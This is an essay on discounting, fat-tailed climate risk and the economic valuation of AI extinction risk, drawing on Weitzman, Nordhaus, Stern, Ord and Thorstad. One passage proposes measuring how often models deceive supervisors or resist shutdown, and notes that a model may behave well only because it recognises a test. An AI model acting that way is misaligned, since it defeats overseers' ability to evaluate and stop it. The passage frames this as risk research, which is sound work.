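Nordhaus's data are less reassuring about the very worst cases. For declines of more than 70%, the exponent was about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75. The expected value becomes infinite once η reaches the exponent, so an η of 2 leaves little margin. (His threshold is one higher because he applied a rule for probability density to an exponent that describes cumulative probability.) These declines also happened in only a few war-torn countries, such as Liberia. Those countries could still trade and receive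 aid, so their histories don't show what would happen if every country collapsed at once.

Nordhaus also argued that climate sensitivity has an upper limit. In Antarctic ice records covering 400,000 years, the raw correlation between temperature and carbon dioxide gives a sensitivity of about 11 °C. This is an overestimate, because warming also releases carbon dioxide. Nordhaus suggested cutting off the probability distribution for sensitivity at around 12 °C.

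Nordhaus objects that, without a floor, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. Weitzman's λ avoids this absurd result. Even at a far higher probability of one in 10 billion, a λ of 1,000 gives a payment of one ten-millionth of a year's consumption, or $8 million if the world consumes $80 trillion a year.

Weitzman replied that infinity was a "side show". A floor makes the result finite, but the result then depends heavily on where the floor is, and nobody knows what λ should be for civilisation. Weitzman wanted economists to admit that their answers were fragile, and he thought the uncertainty favoured caution. If there is a 50% chance that the fat-tailed curve is right, the chance of exceeding 10 °C is 0.7%, which is half the fat-tailed figure but still thousands of times the thin-tailed one. Averaging discount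 factors works the same way, because the case with the larger stakes dominates the average.

### From a large loss to a policy

An infinite expected loss isn't enough to determine the best policy. Nordhaus pointed out that if no policy could stop the worst asteroids, the size of the harm they would cause is irrelevant to policy. Karp and others added that the theorem applies only to the value of the *first* guaranteed unit sent to the future. That unit is infinitely valuable if people might otherwise have nothing. Once they are sure of having something, the next unit has a finite value, so the best amount to send can be far less than everything.

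Millner thinks this reply assumes too much, because nobody can guarantee that anything will reach people after a climate catastrophe. Emissions cuts only make the catastrophe less likely. He worked out when the theorem's problem survives in a model with a real policy choice. Let the probability of very high temperatures T fall as T^(−g), and let consumption fall as T^(−γ). Expected wellbeing is then finite only if

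g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

DICE uses γ = 2, and a simple model of climate feedbacks gives g = 2. With these values, the condition fails whenever η is 1.5 or more, and Nordhaus used η = 2. A policy can restore a finite answer only by making the tail thinner.

Yet Millner found that the physics may not produce such a tail within any fixed period. The higher the climate sensitivity, the longer the planet takes to reach its final temperature, so even an extreme sensitivity can cause only limited warming in two centuries. He still thought the standard models were inadequate, because their damage functions are too mild. In DICE, 10 °C of warming reduces output by 19%. Weitzman calculated that this is equivalent to the economy growing at 1.9% a year instead of 2% for two centuries.

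The criticism Millner found convincing was about the utility function. If wellbeing has a floor, sufficiently unlikely events can't change which policy is best. But someone still has to decide how bad ruin is, and in one of his examples, changing a single parameter of the utility function changed the value of a guaranteed future unit of consumption by a factor of about 100 million. Adding up different people's preferences makes this harder, because the total loss can be infinite when a small minority are extremely averse to risk, even if every individual's loss is finite.

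David Anthoff and Richard Tol's *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (2022) measured how fat the tails were in estimates of the social cost of carbon. Two of the three climate-economy models it examined showed no sign of the problem the theorem describes. The third did when the discount rate was low, so in that model the tail and the discount rate weren't separate issues.

The philosopher Dethier, in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, argues that tests like this miss the point, because Weitzman was criticising the assumptions that go into such models. On his account, Weitzman and Nordhaus mostly agree about the evidence but disagree about whether to count a disaster whose probability nobody can reliably estimate. Nordhaus would work with the best current estimates, leave the rest to expert panels, and revise the policy when surprises come, whereas Weitzman would include the uncertainty in the calculation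 from the start.

Dethier is right that more data won't settle this. But leaving a possibility out of a calculation gives it a probability of zero, which neither economist believed was correct. Nordhaus's approach is reasonable when there will be time to respond to a surprise, but much less so when society might not recover from the first one.

### What happened to the climate tail

Later evidence narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits from 22 studies and put the chance of a value above 7 °C at 5%. By 2021, as Dethier notes, the IPCC's "very likely" range ended at 5 °C, although the IPCC had less confidence in that limit than in the lower one. This leaves about a 5% chance of a value above 5 °C.

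Some of the difference existed from the start. Nordhaus objected that averaging the upper limits of independent studies ignores their combined evidence. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, averaging their upper limits gives both studies equal weight and greatly overstates the uncertainty.

Lowering the limit from 7 °C to 5 °C weakens Weitzman's numbers considerably. His adjustment for warming soils and permafrost raised 7 °C to 11.5 °C, but it raises 5 °C only to about 7 °C. Refitting his fat-tailed curve to a median of 3 °C and a 5% chance of exceeding 5 °C lowers the chance of exceeding 10 °C from 1.4% to 0.2%. If 10 °C would amount to ruin, then with λ = 100 and no discounting, the most worth paying to remove the risk falls from 58% of a year's consumption to 18%.

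Weitzman's argument about not knowing the shape of the tail still holds. A normal curve fitted to the same newer figures gives a chance of about 4 in a billion of exceeding 10 °C, so the two curves' estimates now differ by a factor of about 500,000. The upper limit is also still in dispute. In *Global Warming in the Pipeline* (2023), James Hansen and colleagues put climate sensitivity at about 4.8 °C. A narrower range for temperature also does not narrow the range for damage, which Weitzman considered at least as uncertain.

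### Weitzman's test, applied to AI

Weitzman's 2009 list of disasters comparable to climate change included biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation, "strangelets" (hypothetical particles that might destroy ordinary matter) and "runaway computer systems". Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement" among the exotic possibilities that justify paying attention to tails.

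Weitzman judged climate change the most worrying of the catastrophes he compared, while admitting that this might be "little more than raw intuition". He gave reasons for only two of the comparisons, and they amount to a test of how far our knowledge limits how much harm we should think possible. That knowledge can be a general principle we have before looking at any data (his k) or can come from observation (his n).

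Genetically modified crops do well on the first count because countless mutations have already arisen in the wild, so a gene that people chose for their own convenience is unlikely to take over. Asteroids do well on the second because astronomers know many of their orbits and how often large ones have hit the Earth. Weitzman put the chance of a climate cataclysm in the next two centuries at roughly 10,000 times that of a giant asteroid impact. Climate change does badly on both counts because nothing in the record resembles such a fast release of greenhouse gases.

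He never applied the test to computers, but AI seems to do at least as badly on it as climate change does. A hostile or badly designed system would be limited by its need for electricity and chips, and for now by its need for people to maintain them. But these limits may not hold if people automate more of that work, and nobody has shown that they would keep the harm from becoming ruinous. The evolutionary record isn't reassuring either, because it includes nothing like a machine that can copy itself and improve its own design.

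There is plenty of data on AI, but it may not be the right kind. Millions of harmless conversations with one system show a lot about that system but much less about a more capable successor. Weitzman made the same complaint about climate in 2007, arguing that the world changes too fast for people to gather the data they need. AI changes much faster, and its researchers have no equivalent of the warm periods millions of years ago that climate scientists can study.

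Weitzman based his 5% and 1% figures for climate, however roughly, on published scientific studies, and he knew of no comparable "smoking gun" for any other catastrophe. That was a fair reason to rank climate first in 2009, but it doesn't show that the harm from AI was better understood.

Dethier also concludes that anyone who counts poorly understood climate disasters has to treat other disasters the same way, including AI, which he considers far more speculative. Otherwise the calculation favours whichever danger the analyst happened to model. The analyst also has to count the catastrophic risks of precautions. Weitzman asked how the tail of climate change compares with the tails of remedies such as nuclear power and reflective particles. A measure against AI catastrophe could also have a bad tail, for instance if it gave one government lasting control of the technology.

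### A few per cent needs no fat tail

The dismal theorem is about disasters with no limit on how bad they can get. Human extinction has such a limit, so an analyst can value it using only its probability and a figure for λ. If the probability is a few per cent, the case for paying attention to extinction doesn't depend on the shape of a tail.

Two large surveys have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe. In the *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave 0.38%. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and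 severe loss of human power.

Weitzman's formula turns these into the following payments, with no discounting:

| Estimate | Probability | Most worth paying, λ = 100 | Most worth paying, λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 28% of a year's consumption | 79% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | 75% | 97% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 83% | 98% |

Even the superforecasters' figure justifies a very large payment. But these estimates are opinions, and there's no record of past extinctions to check them against. Both surveys also predate the rapid advances of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say today. The median may also be the wrong summary. Someone who trusted all the respondents equally would use the mean, which was about 16% in the 2023 survey.

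The payments in the table are for removing the risk completely, which no real programme can guarantee. With λ = 100, cutting the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 4.9% is worth about 9.5% of a year's consumption, and cutting it from 0.38% to 0.28% is worth about 9.1%. The initial probability therefore has little effect on the value of a small cut, which depends almost entirely on λ and the size of the cut.

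This makes the disagreement between experts and superforecasters less important than it looks, because both should pay about the same to cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They may still disagree about whether a programme can achieve that cut, since it would remove more than a quarter of the risk superforecasters estimate but only a thirtieth of the risk experts estimate. At λ = 100, a programme that costs 0.1% of a year's consumption breaks even if it cuts the probability by about 0.001 percentage points.

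### What could narrow the estimates for AI?

Climate scientists narrowed their range for climate sensitivity by comparing different kinds of evidence, such as modern temperature records, ancient climates and the physics of clouds. Each kind had its own weaknesses, so a value that fitted all of them was more credible than an estimate based on only one. AI researchers could similarly combine laboratory tests, records of accidents and near misses, and forecasts they can soon check.

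Laboratory tests would be most useful if researchers repeated them on each new generation of models. The tests could measure how often a model deceives its supervisors or tries to avoid being shut down, and whether training that removes the behaviour in one setting also removes it in others. A rate that keeps falling as models become more capable would be evidence against catastrophe. But a model may behave well because it recognises the test, and then even a very large number of good results shows little about how it acts elsewhere.

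Accident records should include how often people used the systems as well as how often something went wrong. Ten serious incidents in a thousand uses and ten in a billion call for different responses. Near misses are especially informative because they show which safeguards failed and which one worked. Forecasts can help too, if experts who disagree about extinction also make different predictions about the next year or two. The results can show whose picture of AI is more accurate, though they won't prove anyone right about extinction.

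This evidence comes mostly from the middle of the distribution. Weitzman wanted climate researchers to spend more effort on the extremes, and for AI that means looking for limits on the harm. One useful experiment would test whether operators can reliably stop a system that is trying to keep running. Another would identify which steps towards a catastrophe still need human help, and how long they are likely to need it. A limit that held for much more capable systems would reduce the risk estimate more than many additional years of harmless use.

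## What changes when the loss is human extinction?

The Ramsey formula values a small amount of extra consumption for people who will be alive to enjoy it. After extinction nobody is alive, so the loss is all the wellbeing that people would have had. Valuing that loss requires a different calculation, in which δ and η have different effects from those they have on a carbon price.

### The price of a year of life

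To compare a year of life with a sum of money, economists divide the wellbeing in the year, u(c), by the wellbeing from one extra unit of consumption, u′(c). The ratio u(c)/u′(c) is the amount of consumption worth as much as the year. Once people are rich, this price rises fast enough to cancel the growth term in the Ramsey formula:

1. The utility function needs a zero, the level at which living another year is no better than not living it. The Ramsey formula works without one, because adding a constant to u doesn't change the value of an extra unit. So we now write u(c) = a + c^(1−η)/(1−η), and choose the constant a to fit what people pay to reduce their risk of death.
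2. If η is above 1, the second part is negative and shrinks towards zero as people get richer. Wellbeing therefore levels off at a.
3. Meanwhile u′(c), which equals c^(−η), falls at the rate ηg.
4. Dividing a nearly constant number by one that falls at ηg gives a price that grows at about ηg.
5. Discounting that price at r = δ + ηg removes the growth and leaves only δ.

Put exactly, the value today of a year of life at time t is

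**e^(−δt) × u(c(t)) / u′(c(0))**

Growth now matters only because a richer life contains somewhat more wellbeing. (With η = 1 wellbeing has no ceiling, so later lives gain a little more from growth.)

Suppose a year of life today is worth six years' consumption, with δ = 1.5%, η = 2 and growth of about 2%, so the discount rate r is 5.5%. In a century people will be 7.4 times as rich, and a year of life will be worth about 375 times today's yearly consumption. Discounting at 5.5% reduces that to 1.5 years' consumption, a quarter of the original six. An analyst who discounted the six without accounting for the rising value of life would get 0.025, about sixty times too little.

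(The six fits the utility functions in *The AI Dilemma*, a forum post extending a model by the economist Charles Jones, where wellbeing can never exceed 7 if η = 2 or 6.5 if η = 3. Over 40 remaining years it makes a life worth 240 years' consumption, well above Weitzman's λ of 100.)

*Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change* raises a related objection within climate policy, that the growth rationale for discounting doesn't fit the most important long-term costs of warming.

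Without the growth term, a higher η no longer offsets a lower δ. In Nordhaus's runs of DICE, δ = 0.1% with η = 3 gave almost the same carbon price as δ = 1.5% with η = 2. But if population and wellbeing stay constant and nothing else threatens humanity, the whole future is worth 1/δ years of present wellbeing, which is 1,000 years with the first pair and 67 with the second. If extinction would happen in fifty years, the lost future is worth 951 years with the first pair and 31 with the second, so the first pair would justify spending about thirty times as much to prevent it.

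### A high η now favours safety

A high η favoured delaying climate action because extra goods add little to the wellbeing of people who are already rich. For the same reason, a high η also makes survival more valuable relative to extra consumption, so the prospect of more goods is a poor reason to risk everyone's life.

In *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a technology that would multiply wellbeing in every future year by k, but which humanity would survive only with probability s. If the future is worth V without the technology, it is worth s × k × V with it, so the gamble is worthwhile only if s is greater than 1/k. This threshold doesn't depend on V, so δ, the size of future populations and any later risk of extinction don't affect it, provided the technology doesn't change them.

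Only k remains, and it depends on η. Suppose the technology makes everyone ten times as rich and a year of life today is worth six years' consumption. The last column below shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking for that gain. The middle column shows the familiar discounting of goods, with δ = 0.1% and growth of 2%.

| η | Worth today of 100 units of goods in a century | Largest extinction risk worth taking to be ten times as rich |
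|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 8% |

Raising η from 1 to 3 cuts the value of the future goods by a factor of about 55 and the acceptable risk by more than two-thirds. Someone who used a high η to argue against urgent climate policy should therefore be more cautious than Stern about risking human extinction for the sake of growth. Jones's results on AI are also highly sensitive to η, according to Markus Academy (2023).

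Jones reached a related conclusion in *Life and Growth* (2010), before he turned to AI. He showed that under standard preferences the value of life may rise faster than consumption, so a society may choose safety over growth as it gets richer. With η = 2 and consumption growing 2% a year, the value of a year of life rises about 4% a year.

A high η still doesn't mean that people should always pay for safety today. If the danger is far off, they can pay for protection later, when they are richer and the sacrifice is smaller, as with Nordhaus's wrinkle. δ also matters again when the cost is temporary. Ord notes that the trade-off between extinction risk and years of delay depends on how we discount, because delay brings a loss now, while survival brings benefits for as long as people last.

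### Nobody left to compensate

In Nordhaus's fiscal experiment, ordinary investment leaves later generations richer than deep emissions cuts would. Greaves cites a similar argument from the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg, who opposed climate measures on the grounds that many unfunded development projects in poor countries offered higher returns.

Neither argument works against a measure that prevents extinction. A dollar invested at 5.5% becomes about $245 in a century, but if humanity has died out, no one is left to own the money. A clinic or a school also produces no benefits without patients or pupils. The investment makes people richer in the futures where they survive, but they can't pass any of that wealth to the people who died in the other futures.

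Opportunity cost still matters when comparing safety measures. At a 5.5% return, a safety fund triples in twenty years. If the danger is more than twenty years away, and a dollar spent then buys more than a third as much safety as a dollar spent today, it is better to wait. This argument can justify delay without giving future lives less weight, but it fails if the danger comes early or the useful work takes twenty years.

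### Stern's 0.1% as a chance of extinction

Stern's δ of 0.1% a year reflected only the chance of extinction, about 10% a century. If the yearly probability of extinction, the *extinction hazard*, is a constant h, the chance that people survive to time t is e^(−ht). Expected wellbeing at time t is therefore e^(−ht) × u(c(t)). This is equivalent to discounting wellbeing at rate h, so a planner who cares equally about everyone acts as though δ were h.

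Stern later defended this more fully with Chichilnisky and Hammond in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (2020). They start from a thought experiment in which someone chooses a policy without knowing who they will turn out to be. Giving them an equal chance of being anyone is fair, but it makes no sense if infinitely many people might live. The prospect of extinction solves this, as long as the chance of survival falls fast enough to keep the expected number of people finite. Each person can then have the same chance of being picked, given that their generation comes into existence. Maximising expected wellbeing from that position means discounting each generation only by its chance of existing.

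*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) extends Quiggin's point that a person's own death is no reason for a society to discount the future. In the paper's model, if a family cares equally about all its members and replaces each death with a birth, it discounts only for the yearly chance that everyone dies at once.

People who reject impatience as a reason to discount the future often accept this kind of discounting. The forum post *The discount rate is not zero* says the idea is widely acknowledged in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, but that members rarely apply it when they picture a vast human future.

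Stern and his co-authors treat the hazard as something human action hardly affects, an assumption that doesn't suit this subject. They list its sources as the ageing of the sun, asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts, but those dangers can't add up to 0.1% a year. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, quotes Ord's estimate that natural dangers have a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century. Stern's rate implies a risk about a thousand times higher over the same period. If that rate is right, almost all of the hazard comes from things people do that policy can change, such as fighting wars and building dangerous technology.

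When a policy changes the hazard, we have to take the hazard out of the discount rate and calculate the chance of survival with and without the policy. For a planner with no impatience and a hazard of 0.1% a year, the future is worth 1,000 years of present wellbeing. Cutting the hazard by a tenth forever raises that to 1,111 years. Cutting it by a tenth for only the next hundred years raises it to about 1,010. An analyst who kept the hazard fixed at 0.1% in the discount rate would find no gain from either policy.

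### Does a high risk make safety worth less?

The temporary cut is worth ten years, which is a tenth of a century. Thorstad shows that with a constant hazard this holds however high the hazard is, using a model he takes from Ord. Let each century be worth v and carry a probability r of extinction, with the value arriving only if people survive the century. Then:

- cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r;
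- anyone who survives it can expect a future worth v/r, counting this century;
- the cut is therefore worth f × r × v/r, which is f × v.

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and removing it completely is worth only one century of life. A cut of a fixed size is worth less when the risk is high, because the people we save today will probably die in some later catastrophe. Taking 0.1 percentage points off a 20% risk gains half a year of wellbeing, while taking it off a 0.2% risk gains fifty years.

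Thorstad uses this against people who believe both that the risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Assuming that later centuries will be better doesn't reconcile these beliefs. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth only half a century, compared with fifty centuries for a 0.2% risk. If value doesn't grow, cutting a starting risk of 20% by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century.

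He also points out that a high risk of extinction could replace pure time preference as a reason to care less about the distant future. But matching Nordhaus's δ of 1.5% a year would require a 78% chance of extinction per century. A 20% chance per century is equivalent to a δ of only 0.22% a year.

Ordinary safety spending still looks like a bargain under this argument. Suppose a programme costs 0.1% of one year's world consumption. If a century is worth only a hundred years of life at today's standard, and each of those years is worth six years' consumption, the programme breaks even by cutting this century's risk by one part in 600,000. Thorstad accepts that such work could be quite valuable, but disputes the claim that its value far exceeds that of everything else.

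Growiec and Prettner argue that people who come to believe in a higher risk of extinction will become more impatient, and therefore less willing to invest in preventing it. They derive this from the discount rates in their model and don't test it against actual behaviour. A high risk of extinction does weaken the case for investments that are useful only if humanity survives, such as a dam or a forest. But Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk. That exception covers every preventive measure worth considering, since people wouldn't pay for one they expected to fail.

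The rest of the paradox is Thorstad's point in another form. Permanently lowering a yearly hazard by 0.01 percentage points adds 111 years to the value of the future if the hazard starts at 0.1%, but only about one year if it starts at 1%.

### A danger that may pass

These results depend on the risk staying high. Many people who worry about extinction believe in a *time of perils*, a dangerous period after which the risk will fall to a very low level. Someone who gets through it can expect a long future, so reducing the danger now is worth far more. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period:

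| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 centuries of life | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period has to be short and the safety afterwards nearly complete. Thorstad doubts both. He argues that hopes of humanity becoming wiser are vague, and that colonies on other planets would do little against engineered diseases or hostile AI. He thinks the best argument comes from economics. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) find that under good policy the hazard first rises with technology and then falls, because richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. This is the reversed effect of η again. Responding to an earlier version by Aschenbrenner alone, Thorstad objected that consumption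 isn't the main cause of the risk and that governments rarely choose the best policy. The 2024 paper relates the hazard to technology, which partly answers the first objection. The second still stands, since each country would rather let others pay for safety.

His paper sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by putting one body in control that can manage every other risk. Critics commenting on Riley Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper thought this a serious omission. One said this possibility is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another, Wei Dai, argued that a civilisation which had already invented everything important could build defences against every known threat without fearing new ones. He thought a risk of 10% a century would then persist only if some threat had no affordable defence, and he put the probability of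 that at perhaps 20%. Others replied that it is unproven that a friendly AI would remove all danger forever, and that if people remain much less capable than their machines, the danger of losing control returns every century.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, distinguishes dangers that last as long as we are exposed to them, such as asteroids and nuclear war, from dangers of a transition. Building the first machines more capable than people may be such a transition. If so, we either die in it or survive it, and it is a mistake to model the danger as a constant risk that recurs every year. At a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years, which is far too pessimistic according to the post.

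The transition view matters even if we aren't confident in it. Suppose the risk this century is 20%, and that if we survive, there is a 10% chance that it drops to 0.1% a century for good and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth about 2.1 centuries of life, compared with 0.1 if the risk were certain to stay high. The unlikely safe future accounts for nearly all of the value, just as the low rate dominated when Weitzman averaged discount factors.

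The same averaging applies to Stern's own figure of 0.1% a year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought was at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, the expected future is 5,500 years long (the average of 1,000 and 10,000), the same as under a single hazard of 0.018%. Because the hazard is a fact about the world, averaging over it doesn't require deciding how much influence to give each moral view.

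Thorstad is right that anyone who claims reducing AI risk is enormously valuable needs to explain why later centuries would be safe. A 10% chance of lasting safety is still a guess, and the estimated value is roughly proportional to it. But assuming a constant 20% risk per century forever is also a forecast, and it is more confident than the evidence supports.

### Do people who are never born count?

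Every calculation so far that values the future at hundreds of years counts people who would never be born as part of the loss. The climate dispute didn't need this assumption. Greaves points out that the standard framework takes the number of people as given, and that using it to compare populations of different sizes commits the analyst to *total utilitarianism*, the view that we should add up everyone's wellbeing, including that of extra people. Chichilnisky and colleagues state the assumption openly by assigning a utility of zero to never existing, so that any life with positive utility counts as a gain.

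According to the *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is then terrible for the people it kills, but a person who never exists has lost nothing. Many people think this way about having children. They think it is wrong to make a child miserable, but they don't think a couple harms anyone by choosing not to have a child who would have been happy.

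On the person-affecting view, extinction is still a huge loss, and δ hardly affects its size. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, they would lose 39 years of wellbeing from immediate extinction at Stern's δ and 30 at Nordhaus's. Including unborn people raises these losses to 1,000 and 67 years. At Stern's δ, a measure that costs 0.1% of a year's consumption is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of extinction by about 1 in 235,000 when only living people count, or by 1 in 6 million when unborn people count too. A government that accepts the person-affecting view could therefore still find that it is spending far too little on safety.

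Ord (2020) argues in Appendix B of *The Precipice* that the view also often has implausible implications, especially about lives so bad that they are not worth living. Nearly everyone agrees that creating such a life would be wrong, even though the person would not have been better off otherwise, because they would not have existed. It is hard to explain why someone's future misery is a reason not to create them if their future happiness is no reason to create them.

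A strict person-affecting view also causes problems for climate policy. Large changes to the economy alter who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations deep emissions cuts would lead to different people being born. Nobody born into the hotter world could say that the cuts would have made them better off. Stern and Nordhaus both ignored this and compared the lives of whoever would be alive in each world. A more moderate person-affecting view does the same, but does not count it as a loss if there are fewer people or none. Someone who holds this view can therefore agree with Stern about carbon, with δ at 0.1%, and consistently value preventing extinction at 39 years instead of 1,000.

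### When people survive

Much of the climate calculation still applies to the many AI catastrophes that would leave survivors. If an AI system damaged power grids and reduced world consumption by 1% for a few years, r would be the right rate for discounting the loss, and investment elsewhere could compensate the people who suffered it.

A larger disaster would change the growth path, so by Heal's rule the analyst would have to compare total wellbeing in each future. A high η would then strengthen the case for protecting the survivors, as it did in the worst climate runs. With η = 3, if survivors had half of today's consumption, an extra unit of consumption would do eight times as much good as it does now.

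Thorstad begins with the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. This claim depends on the survivors rebuilding. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective* summarises a challenge from Alexandrie and Eden, who accept Parfit's ethics but dispute his assumption about population. If the future population stays proportional to the number of survivors, for example, a war that kills 99% of people also prevents 99% of future lives, so extinction is only slightly worse.

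The possibility of survivors also matters when estimating the extinction hazard. According to the reply to Thorstad, only a real chance of extinction justifies discounting later lives. Stern's team cited Martin Rees's 50:50 odds as a chance of humanity's survival, but Thorstad describes them as odds of civilisation collapsing by 2100. If some people would survive the collapse, converting those odds into a 0.7% discount rate treats their descendants as unlikely to exist.

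Permanent loss of human control is harder to value. People might be well fed and numerous but unable to decide anything important about their lives, and neither consumption nor the number of survivors measures that. The size of the loss depends on how much wellbeing they lose. If everyone lost a fifth of their wellbeing forever, the total loss at Stern's δ would equal 200 years of present wellbeing. For a total utilitarian, this is a fifth as bad as extinction. On the moderate person-affecting view, it is about five times as bad as extinction, because the people who lose that wellbeing would exist. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about extinction and lasting disempowerment together, so its median of 5% can't be multiplied by a single figure for the loss.

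## Does the rate still matter if the catastrophe could come within decades?

Two delays affect the present value of a catastrophe: the years from now until it happens, and the years from then until the lost goods or wellbeing would have existed. In the climate dispute, the first delay was a century or more and produced much of the gap between Stern and his critics. If an AI catastrophe came within ten or twenty years, that part of the gap would mostly disappear. The second delay would remain, because extinction in 2036 would still prevent lives in 2300.

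### The two delays, separately

The table shows how many times greater the present value of a loss is at the lower rate than at the higher one. The second column compares r = 1.4% with the critics' 6%, for goods lost when the catastrophe strikes. The last two columns compare δ = 0.1% with δ = 1.5%, for lost wellbeing.

| Years until the catastrophe | Goods lost at that time | One year of wellbeing lost at that time | All wellbeing from then on |
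|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.15 | 17 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 20 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 4 | 61 |

The last column again assumes constant wellbeing and no other threat to humanity, so the lost future, valued at the date of the catastrophe, is worth 15 times as much at Stern's δ as at Nordhaus's. Discounting that value back to today raises the ratio to 61 if extinction is a century away, but only to 17 if it is ten years away. Even immediate extinction would leave a ratio of 15.

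How long the loss lasts can matter more than when it starts. If an AI system damaged power grids in ten years' time and output stayed lower for five years, the present value of the loss would be only 1.8 times as high at a discount rate of 1.4% as at 6%. If output stayed lower by the same amount forever, it would be about 7 times as high.

The answer also depends heavily on whose lives are counted. If only people now alive count, and they have 40 years left on average, extinction in ten years would take an average of 30 years from each of them. Those years are worth 29 today at Stern's δ and 21 at Nordhaus's, so on this view a near date removes most of the disagreement about δ.

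### When might it come?

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) collected forecasts of when AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, or would outperform people at every task. The researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain performs and when computers would match it. Her median date was 2050 when she published in 2020, and 2040 two years later. Tom Davidson used a model of economic growth and got 2043. Two surveys of AI researchers gave medians of about 2060, and a survey of economists gave a date after 2070.

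| Forecast | Median date | Years from 2026 | Factor between 1.4% and 6%, for goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | 2040 | 14 | 1.9 |
| Davidson, 2023 | 2043 | 17 | 2.2 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2050 | 24 | 3.0 |
| AI researchers, two surveys | about 2060 | 34 | 4.8 |
| Economists | after 2070 | over 44 | over 7.6 |

All of these forecasts predate the rapid advances of 2025 and 2026, so the early dates deserve more weight now. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models an "extreme" scenario that unfolds by 2030. A catastrophe in 2030 would reduce the factor to 1.2. But a catastrophe could come years after transformative AI arrives, or never.

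Using a median date also exaggerates how much the rate matters when the forecaster is very unsure. Suppose a catastrophe is equally likely to come in 5 years or in 50. At the average date, 27.5 years away, the present values under the two rates differ by a factor of 3.5. Averaging the discount factors instead, as Weitzman recommended, reduces this to 1.8. At 6%, nearly all the present value comes from the early date, when the two rates give similar values. Anyone who thinks there is a serious chance of catastrophe soon can therefore worry less about r, even if their best guess is several decades away.

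### When the economy grows at 10% a year

Near dates narrow the gap only if growth stays ordinary, and the same technology that brings the danger might also speed up growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses 10% a year as an example, against about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Chow and colleagues define AI that is both transformative and safe as AI that pushes world growth above 30%. Putting these figures for g into the Ramsey formula, r = δ + ηg, gives:

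| Growth of consumption per person | r with Stern's δ and η | r with Nordhaus's δ and η | Factor between them for goods 20 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.1% | 5.5% | 2 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 21.5% | 10 |
| 30% | 30.1% | 61.5% | 530 |

If the economy grew 10% a year, Stern's and Nordhaus's present values for a loss twenty years away would differ by about as much as present values at 1.4% and 6% differ for a loss fifty years away. Their discount rates would be 11.4 percentage points apart. Ten of those points come from η, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, and only 1.4 come from how they weigh generations.

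These high rates are appropriate when people who have become rich lose a fixed amount of goods. If a cyberattack destroyed $1 trillion of equipment after twenty years of 10% annual growth, the loss would be worth $133 billion today with Stern's values and $14 billion with Nordhaus's. The rates aren't appropriate for deaths or for damage that grows with the economy, because the value of those losses rises as people get richer.

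The g in the formula is growth in the consumption of the people who bear the loss. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, an ordinary r would still apply to a family whose income had barely changed, and losing its savings would hurt as much as it does now.

A chance of disaster pulls r down again. Suppose there is a 90% chance of ten years of 10% growth, and a 10% chance of a catastrophe that people survive with half of today's consumption. With Nordhaus's values, a guaranteed unit of goods in ten years is worth 0.12 units now if the growth happens and 3.4 if the catastrophe does. The probability-weighted average is 0.45, which is the same as discounting at 8%, down from 21.5% if the growth were certain. With Stern's values the effective rate is 6.4%, so the risk of catastrophe brings the two men close to agreement. It also makes a strong case for goods that would still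 be useful afterwards, such as food stores and power supplies that work without AI.

### Reading beliefs from bond yields

Nordhaus took his discount rate from market returns. Chow and colleagues instead use market rates to infer what investors expect from AI. They use the *real yield*, a bond's return after inflation, which inflation-linked government bonds show directly.

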